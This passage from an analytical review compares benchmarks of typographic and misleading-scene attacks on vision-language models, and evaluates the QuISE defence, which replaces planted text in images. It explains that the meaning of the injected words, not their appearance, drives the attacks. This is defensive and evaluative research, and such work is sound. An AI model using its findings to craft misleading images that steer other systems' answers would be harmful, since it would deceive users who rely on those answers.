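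Across the 18 models, overall sensitivity (lower is better) ranged from 20.8% for GPT-4.1 to 48.7% for Molmo-7B. GPT-5-Chat had a higher sensitivity than GPT-4.1, at 23.0%, even though it got more of both the misleading pictures (63.8% against 62.8%) and the normal ones (about 83% against 79%) right. Accuracy on misleading pictures (Accₘ) is therefore a better first measure than sensitivity for choosing a model to use with misleading scenes.

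In about 4% of cases, models answered correctly on the misleading picture but incorrectly on the normal one. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was counting books. It mistook two overlapping books for one and counted a receipt as another, which gave the correct answer of two. When the researchers masked the receipt, the answer became wrong. They attribute these cases to such chance associations, but they also reshuffled the options for every query, which could have produced some of them.

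Conditional ASR does not count such lucky corrections. If they made up 4% of GPT-4.1's pairs, its conditional ASR would be 20.8% + 4/79, or about 26%.

The researchers made 76% of the normal pictures by editing, usually to remove the misleading feature, while 81% of the misleading pictures are natural. Editing keeps the two pictures in each pair similar, but it means most baselines come from altered images.

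Letting a model reason before answering had mixed effects on accuracy for the misleading pictures. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.1% to 63.1%, but the reasoning model QVQ-72B scored 51.8%, compared with 58.2% for the related Qwen2-VL-72B without reasoning.

### Four models on the same three benchmarks

The studies above mostly test different models, so it is hard to tell whether a low score comes from a difficult benchmark or a weak model. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tests the same four models on SCAM, SceneTAP and the self-generated attacks. Each model is tested on 8,558 attacked cases, counting SCAM's photographed and synthetic versions separately. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent.

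| Model | SCAM, photographed | SCAM, synthetic | SceneTAP | Self-generated | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 99.0 | 86.8 | 54.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 89.2 | 71.9 | 17.1 | 46.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 86.8 | 72.3 | 11.3 | 43.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 4.5 | 33.2 |

The models rank similarly across the benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini is first and InternVL3.5 last in every column, and only the order of the middle two changes. On SceneTAP, those two differ by 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Their order also differs between the two versions of SCAM, although both versions show the same objects and words. This is modest evidence that the benchmarks measure the same thing, because there are only four models, and one is much stronger and one clearly weaker than the rest.

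The models' scores vary far more across the benchmarks than their ranking does. SCAM is nearly saturated for GPT-4.1-mini, which got about ten of the 1,162 photographs wrong. The same model got almost half of the self-generated attacks wrong, but those questions are harder even without an attack. In the original study, the four models from 2024 averaged only 52.9% on clean pictures.

The figures in the right-hand column depend heavily on the mix of cases, 54% of which are self-generated attacks. In a smaller experiment that drew equally on the three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision together averaged 57% under attack, compared with 45% in the full run.

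Lu and colleagues do not list clean accuracy for each benchmark. Their other figures do set an upper limit on it over all cases, which takes three steps to find for Qwen2.5-VL:

1. Their defence raised accuracy from 46.83% to 78.00%, a net gain of 31.17 points. It also spoiled 0.80% of the answers that had been right under attack, or 0.37 points, so it must have corrected 31.54 points.
2. The defence corrected 73.85% of the errors that the attack had caused. Those corrections are at most the 31.54 points, so the attack caused errors on at most 31.54/0.7385 = 42.7% of questions.
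3. Every question the model answered correctly on the clean image was either still right under attack (at most 46.8%) or turned wrong (at most 42.7%). Clean accuracy was therefore at most 89.5%.

The same calculation gives the following limits for all four models.

| Model | Clean accuracy, at most | Attacked accuracy | Relative drop, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | about 93% | 72.7% | 22% |
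| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | about 90% | 46.8% | 48% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | about 83% | 43.8% | 47% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | about 77% | 33.2% | 57% |

InternVL3.5 would probably rank last even without attacks, and its accuracy under attack partly reflects that. Qwen2.5-VL's three-point lead over LLaVA-OneVision could come entirely from higher accuracy on unattacked inputs.

### Measuring what a defence repairs

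QuISE is a defence that needs no access to a model's internals. The model identifies any text in the picture that might affect its answer, and a program makes two edited copies of the picture, replacing that text with different words in each. The new words are unrelated to the question or the scene. If the model gives the same answer to both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer to the original picture.

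Lu and colleagues evaluate the defence with two rates. The recovery rate covers questions that the model answered correctly on the clean image but wrongly on the attacked one, and is the share that the defence corrects. The harm rate covers questions that the model answered correctly under attack, and is the share that the defence turns wrong. If the defence corrects a question that the model also missed on the clean image, accuracy rises but the recovery rate does not.

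These rates show changes that cancel out in the average. A prompt telling LLaVA-OneVision to inspect suspicious text and logos before answering raised its accuracy by 2.4 points, with a harm rate of 13.0%. The prompt therefore lost about 5.7 points by spoiling right answers and gained about 8.1 points by correcting wrong ones. By comparison, QuISE raised the same model's accuracy by 29.5 points, with a harm rate of 0.5%.

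Across the four models, QuISE had recovery rates of 67.9% to 75.0% and harm rates of 0.5% to 1.1%. The harm rate covers only attacked images, so it leaves out the defence's main drawback, which is lower scores on clean images when the question requires reading. On such questions, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80.5% of its original score, because the defence can erase the text that the question is about. On clean recognition tasks that need no reading, QuISE spoiled none of 9,006 answers from three models. The low harm rate is therefore a fair guide for systems that name objects, but it understates the harm to systems that read text, such as receipts.

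### Changing how the text looks or what it means

Before building the defence, Lu and colleagues tested which property of the attack text makes the attack work. They took 600 attacked pictures, 200 from each benchmark, and altered only the area with the added text. Five changes altered the text's appearance but left it readable: blur, lower contrast, a different font, a slight rotation and a smaller size. Five others changed or removed its meaning by replacing it with a general word such as "object", replacing it with meaningless letters, corrupting some of its characters, erasing it, or covering it with a plain patch.

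| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attacked | 57.08% |
| Appearance changed | 64.64% |
| Meaning changed or removed | 86.57% |
| Clean | 88.92% |

On multiple-choice questions, the attack lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision by 31.8 points. Changing the meaning restored 29.5 of those points, or 93%, while changing the appearance restored 24%.

This is strong evidence that the models respond to what the text means, and it agrees with the random-word controls described earlier. But the 86.57% averages the results of replacing the text and removing it, so it does not show how much harm a meaningless word does compared with no word. The appearance changes were also mild. A blur heavy enough to make the text unreadable would presumably have helped much more, because it would have removed the meaning.

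A second experiment used 1,810 pictures from SCAM and SceneTAP and gave the models no answer options. Replacing the attack text with words unrelated to the question and the picture raised accuracy by 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.0 for LLaVA-OneVision, to nearly the level for pictures without attack text. In the main experiment, which listed answer options, QuISE raised accuracy on these two benchmarks by about 13 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 14 for LLaVA-OneVision, if we weight the benchmarks in the same proportions as in the second experiment.

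The attacks may therefore have done less damage without options. This comparison is the closest these benchmarks come to testing the same attacked pictures in both formats, but it is loose because the free-text experiment used separate replacement texts and left out complex questions and any picture for which the researchers could not make all their planned edits. Running the 1,810 pictures again with the options restored would settle the question for these two models.

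### Which published figures are comparable

The table covers the main benchmarks discussed so far, including those from earlier sections.

| Benchmark | Format | Possible answers | Clean baseline reported | Metric | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated attacks | Options | Up to 7 | Yes | Accuracy | InternVL3.5, in *QuISE* |
| Typographic Dataset | Options | 2 in later studies | Yes | Accuracy drop | LLaVA-1.6, in the original study |
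| SceneTAP | Options and free text | 2, or unlimited | Only pooled with others, in *QuISE* | ASR; accuracy in *QuISE* | InternVL3.5, in *QuISE* |
| SCAM | Options | 2 | Yes | Accuracy | InternVL3.5, in *QuISE* |
| MVI-Bench | Options | 4 | Yes | Accuracy, relative drop | GPT-5 |
| RIO-Bench | Options and free text | 4, or unlimited | Yes | Accuracy; free-text score with a penalty | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| WorldSense, attacked | Options | 4 | Yes | Accuracy, target rate | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
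| MMA-Bench, attacked | Options | 49 | Yes | Accuracy, target rate | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| AdvRobustBench | Options and free text | 4, or unlimited | Through its conditional metric | Conditional targeted ASR | Qwen3-VL-30B |
| DARE | Options | 4, or 16 combinations | All images are clean | Accuracy | Gemini Flash |

The safest comparisons are within one row and one study. SCAM's photographed and synthetic scores for a single model are comparable because the scene, the question and the options are the same. Two models' sensitivities on MVI-Bench are also comparable, as long as the reader checks their accuracy too. In the *QuISE* run, two models' accuracies under attack can be compared on the same benchmark, but they don't measure the attack's effect because the clean score for each benchmark is missing.

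Of the benchmarks in the table, SCAM and the Typographic Dataset match best. Both require an option letter as the answer and use a single false word, and their original studies tested two of the same LLaVA-1.6 models. The two 2024 benchmarks match poorly, although their studies both tested LLaVA-1.5. The table converts all six results to relative drops.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | Attacked | Drop in points | Relative drop |
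|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-13B, SCAM | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 | 41% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B, Typographic Dataset | 86.9% | 54.0% | 32.8 | 38% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B, SCAM | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 | 14% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B, Typographic Dataset | 97.0% | 80.7% | 16.3 | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Typographic Dataset | 87.3% | 45.2% | 42.1 | 48% |
| LLaVA-1.5, self-generated | 50.8% | 9.9% | 40.9 | 81% |

Handwritten notes and printed words reduce LLaVA-1.6's accuracy by similar proportions. The 13B model's two drops differ by eight points, but most of that difference disappears when each drop is measured as a share of clean accuracy, which is lower on the Typographic Dataset. For LLaVA-1.5, two drops that are almost equal in points are 48% and 81% of clean accuracy.

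Even on a common metric, the last two rows do not show how much stronger the self-generated text is, because the longer list of options, the closely related classes and the added sentence were all introduced at once. Qraitem and colleagues made a fair comparison in their own study by pasting a random class and a self-generated one onto the same pictures and keeping the options fixed. Average accuracy was 36.4% with random classes and 19.7% with the strongest self-generated text.

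GPT-4o's results on SCAM and MVI-Bench are not comparable either, although both can be converted to relative drops, of 2.7% and 27.3% respectively. The gap does not show that misleading scenes are ten times as harmful as misleading words, because Chen and colleagues removed many of the pairs that small models had found easy from MVI-Bench, while SCAM still includes its easy pictures.

Comparing defences raises the same problem. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) tests its method on RIO-Bench and several image datasets for CLIP-style models, none of which Lu and colleagues use. Both papers compare their methods with the same two older defences, Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify, but on different images, so their published gains don't show which of the two new methods works better.
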